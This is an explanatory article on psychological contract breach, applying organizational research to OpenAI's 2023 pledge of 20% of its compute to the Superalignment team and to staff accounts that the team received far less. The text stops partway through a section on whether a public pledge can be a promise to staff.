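# Psychological contract breach when AI labs break promises of safety resources

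## What a psychological contract is and when it is broken

A psychological contract is what an employee believes the employer has promised, openly or by implication, in exchange for the employee's work. Organizational psychologists have used the idea since 1960 to explain why people do more or less than their written terms require, and why some lose faith in an employer that has broken no law. A breach is the employee's judgement that the employer has delivered less than it promised.

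Most research on breach concerns pay, promotion, training and job security. Since 2023 the question of breach has also come up at AI companies, some of which have pledged computing power or staff for work on preventing harm from their models. OpenAI made the best-known of these pledges in July 2023, when it promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

Suppose a software engineer hears in a job interview that the firm pays for $3,000 of courses a year, and she takes the job. Her employment contract doesn't mention courses, and after a year and two requests she has received no money. Whether she could win anything in court depends on the written terms and local law. Her psychological contract consists of what she believes the firm promised her, so it includes the course money regardless of the written terms or the law, even if the manager has forgotten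 the conversation.

Suppose instead that nobody mentioned courses, and she assumed the firm would pay because her last employer did. She would miss the same training, but she would have an unmet expectation, not a breach. According to the review *Psychological contracts* (Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall, 2008), an expectation can come from past experience or a guess about the future, while a promise requires some word or act by the other party that a person could take as a commitment. Obligations that an employee derives from earlier jobs or moral values fall outside the psychological contract unless the employer conveyed them as promises.

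Under this definition, a researcher's belief that any company building powerful AI ought to spend heavily on safety is a moral view. A company that spends little breaches its psychological contract with that researcher only if it said or signalled that it would spend more. In practice the boundary is less clear. Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall complain that researchers who study psychological contracts use "promise", "obligation" and "expectation" interchangeably, which gives a disappointed hope the same weight as a broken promise.

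### From the foreman's bargain to the individual's belief

Chris Argyris, an American organizational theorist, coined the term "psychological contract" in 1960 to describe an unspoken understanding between a group of workers and their foreman, in which the workers would produce more and complain less in return for acceptable wages and secure jobs. Two years later, the psychologist Harry Levinson and his colleagues widened the idea after interviewing 874 employees, who described expectations they felt the company was bound to meet. Levinson's group included intangible things in the exchange and traced the expectations to needs, some of them unconscious, so the two parties might not fully know what they wanted from each other. In 1965, Edgar Schein emphasized whether the two sides' expectations matched.

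Denise Rousseau, whose 1989 article prompted most of the modern research, redefined the psychological contract in terms of perceived promises instead of needs. She treated it as one person's belief about what that person and their employer owe each other, so it can exist even if the employer disagrees.

The first change gives the employer much more influence over the contract, as Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall point out. A company can do little about its employees' needs, but it shapes their beliefs about promises every time a recruiter, manager or executive speaks. The second change, treating the contract as one person's belief, leaves out the employer's side of the bargain and makes it unclear who "the employer" is. Some researchers point to the immediate manager, others to senior executives, who decide on pay and security. Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall suggest that employees may have separate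 exchanges with both. At an AI company, the executive who announces safety resources and the manager who tells a researcher how many chips are free this week may well be different people.

Researchers commonly sort the contents of these contracts into two kinds. A transactional contract is a narrow economic exchange over a limited period, such as high pay for high performance. A relational contract is open-ended and includes intangible things such as loyalty, support and meaningful work. Rousseau treated them as the two ends of a scale, but researchers using questionnaires have not been able to classify individual items consistently. Training, for example, has been found to be transactional, relational, and a category of its own. Research resources would be at least as hard to classify, since they can be counted like money but people want them for the sake of the work. Some scholars add another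 kind, ideological currency, for promises to serve a cause.

### A judgement and a feeling

Until 1997 researchers used "breach" and "violation" as synonyms. *When employees feel betrayed* (Morrison and Robinson, 1997) used "breach" for the belief that the organization has failed to meet an obligation, and limited "violation" to the anger and betrayal that people often feel as a result.

The engineer who never got her training money perceives a breach when she compares what she was told in the interview with her empty course account and concludes that the firm has fallen short. She may not mind, perhaps because she had no time for courses anyway or because she knows the firm lost its largest customer that spring. But if she has worked weekends all year, believing she was keeping her half of a bargain, she may feel cheated. That feeling is called violation, and it depends on perceiving a breach,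 though not every perceived breach leads to it.

Survey evidence gives decent support for treating breach and violation as different things. Suazo (2007), in *Implications of the Affective Response to Psychological Contract Breach*, gave 196 customer-service employees of a large American company one set of statements about kept promises and another about feelings, including "I feel extremely frustrated by how I have been treated by my organization." A factor analysis, which groups questions by how closely their answers move together, separated the two sets, and earlier studies had found much the same split. Because the employees responded to both sets in one questionnaire, the study does not show that the judgement of breach came before the feelings.

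Because breach is an employee's judgement, it can also be mistaken. An employee may sincerely believe that an employer broke a promise when, by any fair reading, the employer kept it. If a firm delivers half of what it promised and no employee notices, there is no breach in this sense. An outside audit of an AI company's chips could therefore establish whether the company met its pledge, but only the researchers could say whether they perceived a breach.

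### How researchers measure breach

Researchers measure breach by asking employees about it, and the way they ask affects what they find. Hollinshead and Paul's *Psychological Contract Breach* (2020), written for QIC-WD, an American centre on workforce development, distinguishes global measures, composite measures, and composites that weight each promise by how important it is to the respondent.

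With a global measure, employees judge overall how well their employer has kept its promises. Suazo used the best-known one, five statements that Sandra Robinson and Elizabeth Morrison published in 2000, with answers on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement is that the employer "has come through in fulfilling the promises made to me" at the time of hiring. The measure is short, works in any industry, and lets employees decide which promises matter.

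Its weakness is that a low score does not show which promise was broken or how large the gap was. Someone with one serious grievance can score the same as someone with six small ones. The wording about hiring is also a problem in the AI case, because an employee who joined in 2021 and heard a safety pledge in 2023 could truthfully agree that the company had kept every promise it made at recruitment, even if it later broke the pledge.

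A composite measure goes through the promises one at a time. Cassar, Briner and Buttigieg, in *What's in a broken promissory obligation?*, built an unusually detailed one at a factory that makes switch components for cars, where 420 of 620 employees replied. They drew up a list of employer obligations from company documents, had four managers check it, and tried it on thirteen employees. Six items survived: support at work, salary, working arrangements, career advancement, benefits and incentives, and training. Respondents then went through the same six items five times, rating a different kind of shortfall each time. In the engineer's case the five would look like this:

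- Delay: the course money arrives, but a year late.
- Magnitude: she gets $1,000 of the $3,000.
- Type: the firm offers in-house videos in place of the outside courses it described.
- Inequity: a colleague in the same grade got the full sum.
- Imbalance: she has given the firm far more than she has had back.

The five sets of answers correlated as aspects of a single underlying breach, and the result held in a second organization with 189 respondents. Employees who report late delivery also tend to report getting too little or the wrong thing. A researcher who asks only about amounts will still detect much of the grievance but will not learn what it consists of.

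Item-by-item measurement can only find breaches of promises that are on the list. Hollinshead and Paul make this criticism even of weighted composites, since employees can rank only the items they are given. The simple version also weights every item equally, so a cancelled course counts as much as a missing raise. The wording of the questions can also bring back the confusion between promises and expectations. Cassar and colleagues measured magnitude by asking whether the obligations were "less than the amount that you expect", so a worker with inflated hopes would report a breach even if the employer had kept its promises.

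With either method, most studies question people only once, which can distort the answers. Suazo reports an estimate by Neil Conway and Rob Briner that as many as 90% of studies of breach and its outcomes collected all their data at a single point in time. Employees in such a study recall the promise while judging how well the employer kept it, and a person who is already unhappy may remember a firmer promise than the employer made.

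### How common breach is

Robinson and Rousseau (1994), in *Violating the psychological contract*, avoided part of that problem by surveying 128 graduates of a management programme twice, at graduation, just after employers had recruited them, and two years later. About 55% reported that their employer had violated the contract. The study predates the 1997 distinction, so its "violation" covers what researchers now call breach. Its subtitle, *Not the exception but the norm*, fairly summarises that figure, although a sample of 128 leaves a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points either way, and the percentage combines trivial failures with serious ones. Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall, whose review includes later work, also conclude that employees experience breach quite frequently.

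It is uncertain how far this applies to AI researchers. Suazo criticizes the field for studying mostly managers and people with business degrees. That is a defect for most purposes, but it helps a little here, because well-paid graduates with other job offers resemble the staff of an AI company more than factory workers do. Still, the 1994 respondents were judging the ordinary terms of management jobs, so the 55% is best used as a rough base rate. If more than half of new recruits in an ordinary profession perceive a breach within two years, it would be unsurprising to find some perceived breach among the staff of a fast-growing AI company. The more interesting questions are which promise staff think was broken, how large the gap was, and what they did next.

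### Why compute and headcount are a special kind of promise

Compute, headcount, money and access to the company's models can together be called safety resources. Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialized chips, used to train and study AI models. Headcount is the number of positions a team may fill.

Safety researchers need compute in roughly the way chemists need laboratories. To test whether a new training method stops a model from telling users what they want to hear, a team has to train some copies of the model with the method and some without, repeat the runs to rule out chance, and put thousands of questions to each copy. Each step uses chips. Studying a model's internals takes no less compute, since researchers must run the model over and over and record what happens inside it. With a fraction of the chips, the team can do fewer runs or use a smaller model, which may not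 show the behaviour at all. Headcount also limits the work, because somebody has to build the experiments and keep them running.

Researchers inside a company also have few ways around a shortage of chips. The company's largest models run on machines it owns or rents, and safety teams share these chips with the teams that train the next model and serve paying customers. An engineer who loses her budget for courses can pay for one herself, but a safety researcher cannot buy a few thousand chips and usually could not take the company's model elsewhere to study it.

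This makes compute different from most of the inducements (the things an employer offers in the exchange) that organizational researchers have studied. An employee who doesn't receive a promised bonus can still do the job, but a safety researcher who doesn't receive promised compute loses part of the job, along with the results, publications and reputation that would have come from it. Psychological contracts rest on reciprocity, and here the employer's failure to deliver also limits what the researcher can give in return. This is an inference from the theory, since the classic surveys did not cover people whose main tool was a share of a company's chips.

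The standard questionnaires would measure such a breach only indirectly. The *Psychological Contract Inventory* (2008), which is widely used, includes items on secure employment, opportunities for promotion and help with skills that other employers would value. Of the six obligations on the factory list, only "support at work" and "working arrangements" are close to research equipment. The five kinds of shortfall are easier to apply to safety resources. Chips can arrive months late, in smaller numbers than the company announced, or as an older model too slow for the planned experiment, and a product team can get the allocation that a safety team was waiting for. If a company pledges a specific amount, such as 20% of its compute, the size of the shortfall can in principle be measured, provided that the company and its researchers agree on what the 20% is a share of.

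## OpenAI's 20% compute pledge: what was promised and what arrived

OpenAI made the pledge on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, a post by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Sutskever was a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Leike was head of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They wrote that superintelligence, meaning hypothetical AI systems much smarter than humans, might arrive within the decade and that OpenAI had no way to control it. They would jointly lead a new team that would try to solve the problem in four years.

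The pledge appears twice in the post, with different wording. In the opening lines, OpenAI is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it commits the same share, "over the next four years", to working out how to align superintelligence. Only the second version gives a period, and neither includes a yearly schedule. Both commit the compute to the work, and OpenAI never assigned all of it to the new team in the post. Sutskever and Leike called the team their "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. They also described the team's work as additional to existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer, so OpenAI could hardly count ordinary product safety towards the 20%.

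Three weeks later Leike explained the terms to the podcast host Daniel Filan, who published the interview as a transcript, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). Leike defined "secured to date" as all the compute OpenAI had access to at that moment plus all the compute it had put in purchase orders for. He said the company wanted a number large enough to show that it was serious, but that a much larger one would have raised doubts about whether OpenAI could keep the promise and still train leading models. He thought 20% was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment, and plausibly more than all the others combined.

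Filan asked whether the team would keep the same proportion as OpenAI acquired more chips. Leike left that open, saying the team might need much less than the pledged amount, or might need a lot more and have to ask for it. He was optimistic that the team could get more if it had a good way to use it.

The plan depended on compute far more than on staff. Sutskever and Leike wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it at large scale. Leike estimated that the team had about 20 people, guessed it would have 30 by the end of the year, and doubted it would grow past 100 within the four years.

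OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date", not a fifth of whatever it might own in 2027, but other people soon restated the promise more generously. *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (AIwire, 2023) kept "secured to date", but also quoted a post in which Leike wrote only that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post wrote of a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include chips not yet bought. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, introduced the pledge as "over 20% of their computational resources".

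### Quarterly budgets and refused requests

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune report published ten months after the announcement, gave the first detailed account of what the team received. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI had never given the team the promised compute. They said the team had received far less through the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter even though the pledge covered four years.

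Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects that came up between quarterly meetings. Kahn's sources said leadership routinely rejected the Superalignment team's flex requests, although the team's total compute budget was far below the promised 20%. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's requests for comment.

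One source added that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. The team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year for four years, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a small-scale stand-in for humans supervising a superintelligence. But according to Kahn's source, the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Staffing came closer to what Leike had expected. He had guessed the team would have 30 people by the end of 2023, and about 25 were left in May 2024.

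Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested shares in the company, or both. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it, though Altman said that it had never done so and that he had not known about the clause. The risk the sources took makes their accounts somewhat more credible, but they were close to a single team and probably shared its frustrations. They were in a good position to know what the team had requested and received, but less so to know how much compute OpenAI had in total. Still, they all agreed that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company gave Kahn no figure of its own.

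### The November 2023 crisis

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman the news. The staff rebelled, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the firing, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever left the board. He remained an employee until the following May but never returned to work. Some journalists reported that he still led the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to its work after Thanksgiving and no part in directing it.

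Five of the sources told Kahn that the compute problems worsened after the crisis. They said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. One source disputed this account and said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

When the shortage began affects how one judges the company. If it began in November, OpenAI may have meant to deliver and then stopped after a crisis that cost the team its strongest advocate. If it began in the first quarter, the crisis explains much less. The dissenter was alone on this point, but the others' accounts partly support it, because a team that *never* came close to 20% was also far from it between July and November. The crisis could have made the shortage worse, but it can't explain those four months. A more innocent explanation is that the team wasn't ready to use the compute.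 Leike told Filan in July that the team still had a lot of work to do to figure out how to use the compute wisely.

### Two resignations and the end of the team

Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024. In a warm statement reported by Fortune (2024), he called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and endorsed Altman, Murati, the president Greg Brockman, and his own successor, Jakub Pachocki. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build "both safe and beneficial" artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as a person in all areas. He said he was leaving for a project personally meaningful to him.

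Leike resigned the same week. His last day was Thursday, according to CNN (2024), and on Friday he explained why in a series of posts on X. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that the dispute had reached "a breaking point". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) takes its headline from his complaint that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that over the previous few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute", which made its research increasingly hard.

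In the passages these outlets quoted, Leike complained of a compute shortage but did not mention the 20%. His phrase "past few months" fits the accounts of the five sources who saw things get worse after November, though the problems could have started earlier. The team's two leaders resigned within days of each other and gave opposite public verdicts on the company, so their resignations alone don't show what went wrong.

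On the same Friday, Goldman and Kahn relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team into its broader research efforts. The company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. The team had existed for a little over ten months of its planned four years. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, a column for The Information, Holmes explained that OpenAI preferred to have these researchers inside its main research arm rather than isolated from it. That is a respectable argument, and the 2023 post had already expected many teams to contribute. Holmes nonetheless thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

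Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X that Saturday. They thanked him and wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy", a remark quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They promised to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model", and Quartz quoted their list of what this would take, including rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn read the reply as a shift from theoretical work on future models towards testing models under development. That may be too strong, since a forum copy of part of the text, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, includes a promise to continue "safety research targeting different timescales". Altman and Brockman also accepted that safety standards might delay releases. They did not address Leike's complaint about compute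 in any of the quoted passages.

Later that month OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee with Altman as one of its leaders. A second report by Fortune (2024) described it as a new team with the same job as the Superalignment team. The comparison is loose, because the committee was meant to make recommendations on safety and security decisions across OpenAI's projects, whereas the Superalignment team did research that required chips.

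### The figure of 1% to 2%

For almost two years, the only public account was that the team got far less than 20%. Then, in April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker, which Semafor covered on 6 April in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). This section relies on secondhand accounts of their findings about compute. *OpenAI #16*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the relevant passages at length under the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake". Its selection is therefore unlikely to flatter OpenAI, but Tech Brew, a business news site, took the same range for the team's compute from the article.

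As quoted there, four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that the team had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher on the team said that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Farrow and Marantz wrote that the pledge was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, and Leike told them it had been an effective way to keep staff. They also reported that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

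According to Farrow and Marantz, OpenAI disputes the team's belief that it was reserving its better hardware for work that made money. In the quoted passages, the company does not contest the 1% to 2% figure. Murati's remark needs caution for another reason, which is that Farrow and Marantz paraphrase it, and it is unclear from the extract whether it came from Leike, from Murati or from someone they told.

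Four people gave the same range, which is better evidence than the earlier "far less". It is still an estimate by insiders, and the extract does not show whether they counted chips or computing work. The difference could be large, since a team with 2% of the chips would do only about 1% of the work if all its chips were old and half as fast as the newer ones used elsewhere.

### What 20% could have meant

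The pledged 20% and the insiders' estimate of 1% to 2% have different denominators, so comparing them doesn't establish that OpenAI delivered a tenth or less of what it promised. The pledge was a share of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The estimate was a share of the company's compute, apparently while the team was at work, and OpenAI was buying chips all that time.

None of these reports gives OpenAI's total compute, so the numbers below are illustrative. They treat the compute secured by July 2023 as 100 units, counting chips on order as Leike did. The table covers the three possibilities that Kahn's source described, with round numbers for the back-loaded one. The last column assumes that OpenAI's total compute has tripled to 300 units while the pledge stays tied to the original 100.

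| Reading of the pledge | Units in years 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Year 1 as a share of 100 units | Year 1 as a share of 300 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units held every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20% | 6.7% |
| 5 units a year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5% | 1.7% |
| Back-loaded | 2, 2, 2, 14 | 2% | 0.7% |

If the fleet had tripled to 300 units and OpenAI meant 5 units a year, the team could have received what the company intended, about 1.7% of the fleet, and truthfully reported 1% to 2%. Growth shrinks the apparent shortfall even under the strictest reading, a promise of 20 units. With a fleet of 300 units, 1% to 2% is 3 to 6 units, or 15% to 30% of that promise. If the fleet had stayed at 100 units, it would be 1 to 2 units, or 5% to 10%.

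This defence requires the fleet to have grown a lot in the ten months the team lasted. Five units fall to 2% of the fleet only when it reaches 250 units, and to 1% only at 500. Leike's definition makes that growth harder to achieve, because the 100 units already included chips on order. If, for example, 40 units were running in July 2023 and 60 were still to come, OpenAI would have had to multiply its working chips by two and a half just to reach 100. If the pledge meant that the team would hold 20 units every year, no plausible growth would be enough, because 20 units are 2% of a fleet of 1,000, ten times what OpenAI had secured at the start.

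The 5-unit reading also strains the wording of the pledge. A team that holds 5 units for four years never has more than 5% of the July 2023 compute at once. Its share reaches 20% only if one adds up its four years of use and compares the total with a single year of the fleet's. That method might suit rented computing time, which a company buys by the hour and uses up, but someone who reads that a company is "dedicating 20% of the compute" would more naturally picture a fifth of the machines. The phrase "over the next four years" allows either reading.

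The wording gives OpenAI a partial excuse, because a small allocation in the first year does not by itself prove that the company broke its word. Kahn's sources said the team never came close to 20% of OpenAI's July 2023 compute, so later growth of the fleet cannot explain the shortfall they described. But a company that spread the allocation evenly or left most of it until later would also have been far below 20% in May 2024.

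The refused requests are harder to excuse than the percentage. Leike's description to Filan in 2023 suggested that the team might use much less than the full amount but would have the compute when it needed it. On that understanding, low use was not a failure, but refusing requests from a team far below its limit plainly was. If the schedule was back-loaded, executives might have had a reason to refuse, but they could have told the team about the schedule, and Kahn's source said nobody did. Murati's remark that the promise was unrealistic, if Farrow and Marantz have it right, also fits badly with such a schedule, because a promise of 2 units in the first year would have been easy to keep.

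OpenAI then closed the team in its first year, before it could receive a larger share. The 2023 wording still allowed OpenAI to spend the rest of the 20% on superintelligence alignment through other teams. Neither the quoted parts of Altman and Brockman's 2024 reply nor the denial quoted in 2026 includes a figure for such spending.

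## How a public safety pledge becomes a promise to staff

OpenAI made its 20% compute pledge in a public post, in which Sutskever and Leike did not promise the compute to any particular employee. An outside reader who later heard that the team had received far less could dismiss the pledge as another empty corporate announcement, but a researcher on the team had more reason to think that OpenAI had broken its word to her. The difference comes from who repeats the pledge to whom after publication, what an employee gives up because of it, and what she concludes from watching her colleagues.

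### From an announcement to an obligation

In 1995 Rousseau specified that the beliefs in a psychological contract concern an exchange and are "shaped by the organization". *I didn't promise, I said inshallah* (Aldossari, Robertson and Chaudhry, 2022), a study of two Saudi organisations, starts from this definition and separates explicit promises from implicit ones. Explicit promises are written or spoken, such as the terms of an employment contract, an email from a senior manager or a line manager's assurance. Employees infer implicit promises from how the company has treated people in the past and from what they see happen to others.

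The 20% pledge began as an explicit statement. For most of OpenAI's staff it was company news, but the Superalignment team had it in writing from its two leaders. That made it close to a textbook explicit promise to the team, except that it was public.

A public safety pledge comes closer to a personal promise when someone uses it to persuade a particular person, as when a recruiter cites it to a candidate as a reason to sign. Aldossari and colleagues list recruiters, managers and mentors among the people who convey promises on an employer's behalf. Nielsen, Sharma and Goering (2025), in *Impact, Interrupted*, describe the same process for an organization's mission. Recruiters present the cause to candidates, managers keep returning to it after hiring, and employees come to believe that the employer is obliged to support it.

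OpenAI's pledge seems to have worked this way on existing staff. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that it "was a pretty effective retention tool," in a passage that thezvi quotes. His remark doesn't show that OpenAI designed the pledge to keep staff, or how many people stayed because of it, but he led the team and was in a good position to know why its members stayed. The team was also hiring at the time, so the pledge may have helped to recruit people.

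Next, staff rely on the pledge. Suppose a researcher has two job offers, and the one from the AI company pays $100,000 a year less. She takes it because the recruiter tells her that the safety team will have a fifth of the company's compute. She has given up salary for the pledge, and in her mind it is part of the exchange. Staying can have the same effect on a researcher who was already on staff in July 2023, if she later turned down an outside offer because of the pledge.

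OpenAI's early staff made similar sacrifices over a different commitment. In the article that thezvi excerpts, Farrow and Marantz write that Altman told early recruits OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit, and that programmers took significant pay cuts to work there.

Employees can come to believe in a promise through their colleagues, without hearing the original statement. Aldossari and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Penny Dick of a British police force, where most officers believed the force had implicitly promised to let them move from full-time to part-time work, after watching colleagues do so. Likewise, a researcher who joined a safety team months after a pledge and never read it might hear teammates plan experiments around the promised chips and assume she would get a share.

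Colleagues can also weaken the belief by telling her that nobody at the lab takes the number literally. Rousseau and René Schalk observed that social norms largely determine whether people hear a promise as a commitment to do something or only to try. The Arabic phrase in Aldossari and colleagues' title means "if God wills", and they explain that in practice a speaker who adds it may or may not deliver. Staff at a start-up whose executives regularly miss the targets they announce might come to hear "20%" in much the same way.

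### Ideological currency

Economic and social rewards don't explain why a researcher would want this promise. Thompson and Bunderson (2003), in *Violations of principle*, proposed that employers and employees also trade in a third, ideological currency, in which the employer promises to serve a cause the employee cares about. The table is based on Nielsen and colleagues' description of the three currencies.

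| Currency | What the employer gives | What the employee gives | Who benefits from the employer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Reasonable pay, safe conditions, some short-term guarantee of work | The duties of the role | The employee |
| Socioemotional | Support, longer-term job security | Commitment and loyalty | The employee |
| Ideological | Visible commitment to a cause | Willing effort, advocacy for the cause, sometimes sacrifice | Other people |

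The last column shows why ideological breach is unusual. When a hospital neglects the health of the public, the community suffers, but the doctors' pay and careers may be unaffected. *Serving the cause when my organization does not* (Deng, Coyle-Shapiro and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue that tit-for-tat reciprocity can't fully explain how employees respond.

A doctor in that hospital can still have a complaint of her own. She gave her work on the understanding that it would help patients, and the hospital used it for something else. She is like someone who donates to a famine charity and finds that it spent the money on offices. The donor has lost only what she meant to give, but she has a fair grievance. Thompson and Bunderson add the psychological reason that an employer who acts against an employee's deepest values threatens her idea of who she is. A doctor who thinks of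 herself as a healer has to explain to herself why she works there.

A shortage of compute sets back both the safety researchers' careers and the cause they work for. The ideological loss also extends beyond the safety team. A product engineer who would never have used the chips may have chosen the company partly because it promised them to safety work, so she can also perceive a breach.

The theory also implies that more pay would be a poor remedy. A late bonus repairs a broken promise about pay because the money goes to the person who lost it. If a company gives safety researchers a raise instead of the promised chips, the research remains undone and the people it would have protected get nothing. Some researchers might see the raise as payment for their silence. Others, with a mortgage and unvested shares, might accept it and keep working. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Nielsen and colleagues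 tested whether a raise makes up for an ideological breach, so the implication about pay remains an inference.

### What surveys have found

The evidence on ideological breach is sparse and mixed. Bunderson (2001), in *How work ideologies shape the psychological contracts of professional employees*, surveyed medical professionals, whose employer is both an administrative organization and a place to practise their profession. Breaches of administrative obligations were most strongly associated with dissatisfaction, departures and thoughts of quitting. Breaches of professional obligations were mainly associated with lower commitment to the organization, lower productivity and less satisfied clients.

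If a safety pledge is a professional obligation, Bunderson's result suggests that breaking it would do more to worsen employees' attitudes toward the lab and slow their work than to make them quit. But a broken promise of compute is hard to classify as professional or administrative, because turning down a request for chips is an administrative decision that stops professional work.

Deng and colleagues studied doctors and nurses at a large public hospital in China whose mission statements promised to put life and social responsibility first. They surveyed employees three times, three to four weeks apart, and asked supervisors to rate the employees' behaviour at the end. Of the 771 people who received the first questionnaire, 362 gave usable answers throughout. Those who perceived a larger ideological breach brooded on it more in the following weeks, particularly if being a doctor or nurse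 was a big part of their identity. Employees who brooded more also tended to reflect more on their professional values, and those who reflected more tended to give patients more voluntary help and put more effort into improving their own skills.

This chain of small effects suggests that some employees try to make up for what their employer has neglected, but the overall effect is tiny. Even among staff who identified strongly with their profession, each extra point of perceived breach on a five-point scale predicted an increase of only 0.005 points in the supervisor's rating of extra help through this chain. The average breach score was 1.65, where 1 meant strong disagreement that the hospital had failed its obligations. Most of the sample therefore perceived little breach, and the study provides almost no evidence of how people behave when they feel seriously let down.

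Nielsen and colleagues invited 72,549 alumni of a Midwestern American university, and 1,491 with full-time jobs, about 2%, took part and gave usable data. The researchers asked them to describe their employer's cause in their own words and then rate how far the employer had met its obligations to that cause. One of the seven items was "commitment of resources toward advancing the stated cause", which is very close to a safety pledge.

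The same survey measured thwarted prosocial impact, the belief that an employer limits the good its employees could do through their jobs. A safety researcher whose manager keeps refusing her requests for chips would probably recognise this belief. People who felt thwarted rated their employers lower on the cause. Those who gave lower ratings also admitted to more slacking, and co-workers rated them as less inclined to defend the employer or speak well of it.

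A year later, 114 of the 786 participants the researchers traced had left voluntarily. Those who had felt thwarted were somewhat more likely to have done so. But employees' ratings of how well the employer had served its cause had no significant direct link to leaving, and the only significant indirect link, through slacking, was very small.

The Chinese hospital staff did slightly more after a breach, while the American alumni did less. This may be partly because Deng and colleagues measured effort on behalf of patients, whereas Nielsen and colleagues measured effort and praise for the employer. A doctor could stay late for her patients but stop defending the hospital to her friends, which would be consistent with both findings.

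Deng and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Vantilborgh, Bidee and colleagues, *Effects of ideological and relational psychological contract breach and fulfilment*, as one of the few to suggest that ideological breach increases effort. Its subjects were volunteers, who have no pay to weigh against the cause. *Ideological currency in psychological contracts* (2011), a study of Dutch middle managers in education, showed that a school's support for its ideals helped explain how much managers felt they owed the school, even after accounting for the rest of the exchange.

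This is thin evidence for claims about AI labs. Deng and colleagues call the evidence on behaviour scant. Their study and the one by Nielsen and colleagues both adapted Bingham's 2005 questionnaire, so a flaw in it would affect both results. Neither study followed employees before and after an employer broke a specific pledge of resources, and none of these samples consisted of AI researchers.

### The former employees' brief

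The most direct testimony from a lab concerns OpenAI's charter. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge in California to accept a brief in Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI and Altman of betraying the nonprofit mission Musk had helped to establish (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). OpenAI was planning to restructure its business, and the former employees argued that removing the nonprofit's control would breach the trust of staff and donors who had joined or supported OpenAI because of its commitments, according to MLex's summary of the filing (2025, *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit*). The Decoder reported that the twelve had worked there between 2018 and 2024 and described the nonprofit structure as a critical condition for their involvement.

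In its public charter, OpenAI committed to making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone, giving priority to safety research and avoiding a race that might lead developers to cut corners. Todor Markov, one of the twelve, said in a declaration that he had come to see the charter as a "smoke screen" and "something to attract and retain idealistic talent". He also accused Altman of lying to employees about exit agreements. OpenAI did not comment directly on that accusation, but replied that its nonprofit would remain and its mission would stay the same.

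These accounts show former employees treating a public document as a commitment they had relied on when they took their jobs. The accounts have obvious weaknesses as evidence. The twelve were recalling their reasons for joining after they had left and come to disagree with the company's direction. Most had worked on safety or policy, so their accounts are limited evidence of why other people joined. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor. The judge later declined to accept the brief because it made factual assertions and didn't help her with the legal questions before her, so the court never tested its claims.

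Markov had a financial reason to keep quiet. He told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. His case fits the idea that money doesn't settle an ideological grievance, though one case can't show how common that is. The brief concerned the charter and the company's structure, so it is not evidence that the 20% pledge drew anyone to OpenAI.

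### Can a pledge to the public be a promise to staff?

OpenAI could object that it was telling the public how it planned to use its compute, and that announcing a plan does not commit a company to its employees. If a car maker announces a factory in Ohio and then cancels it, an accountant in its Detroit office has no grounds to feel cheated. Companies often change published plans, and if every change broke a promise to the whole workforce, the word "promise" would mean very little.

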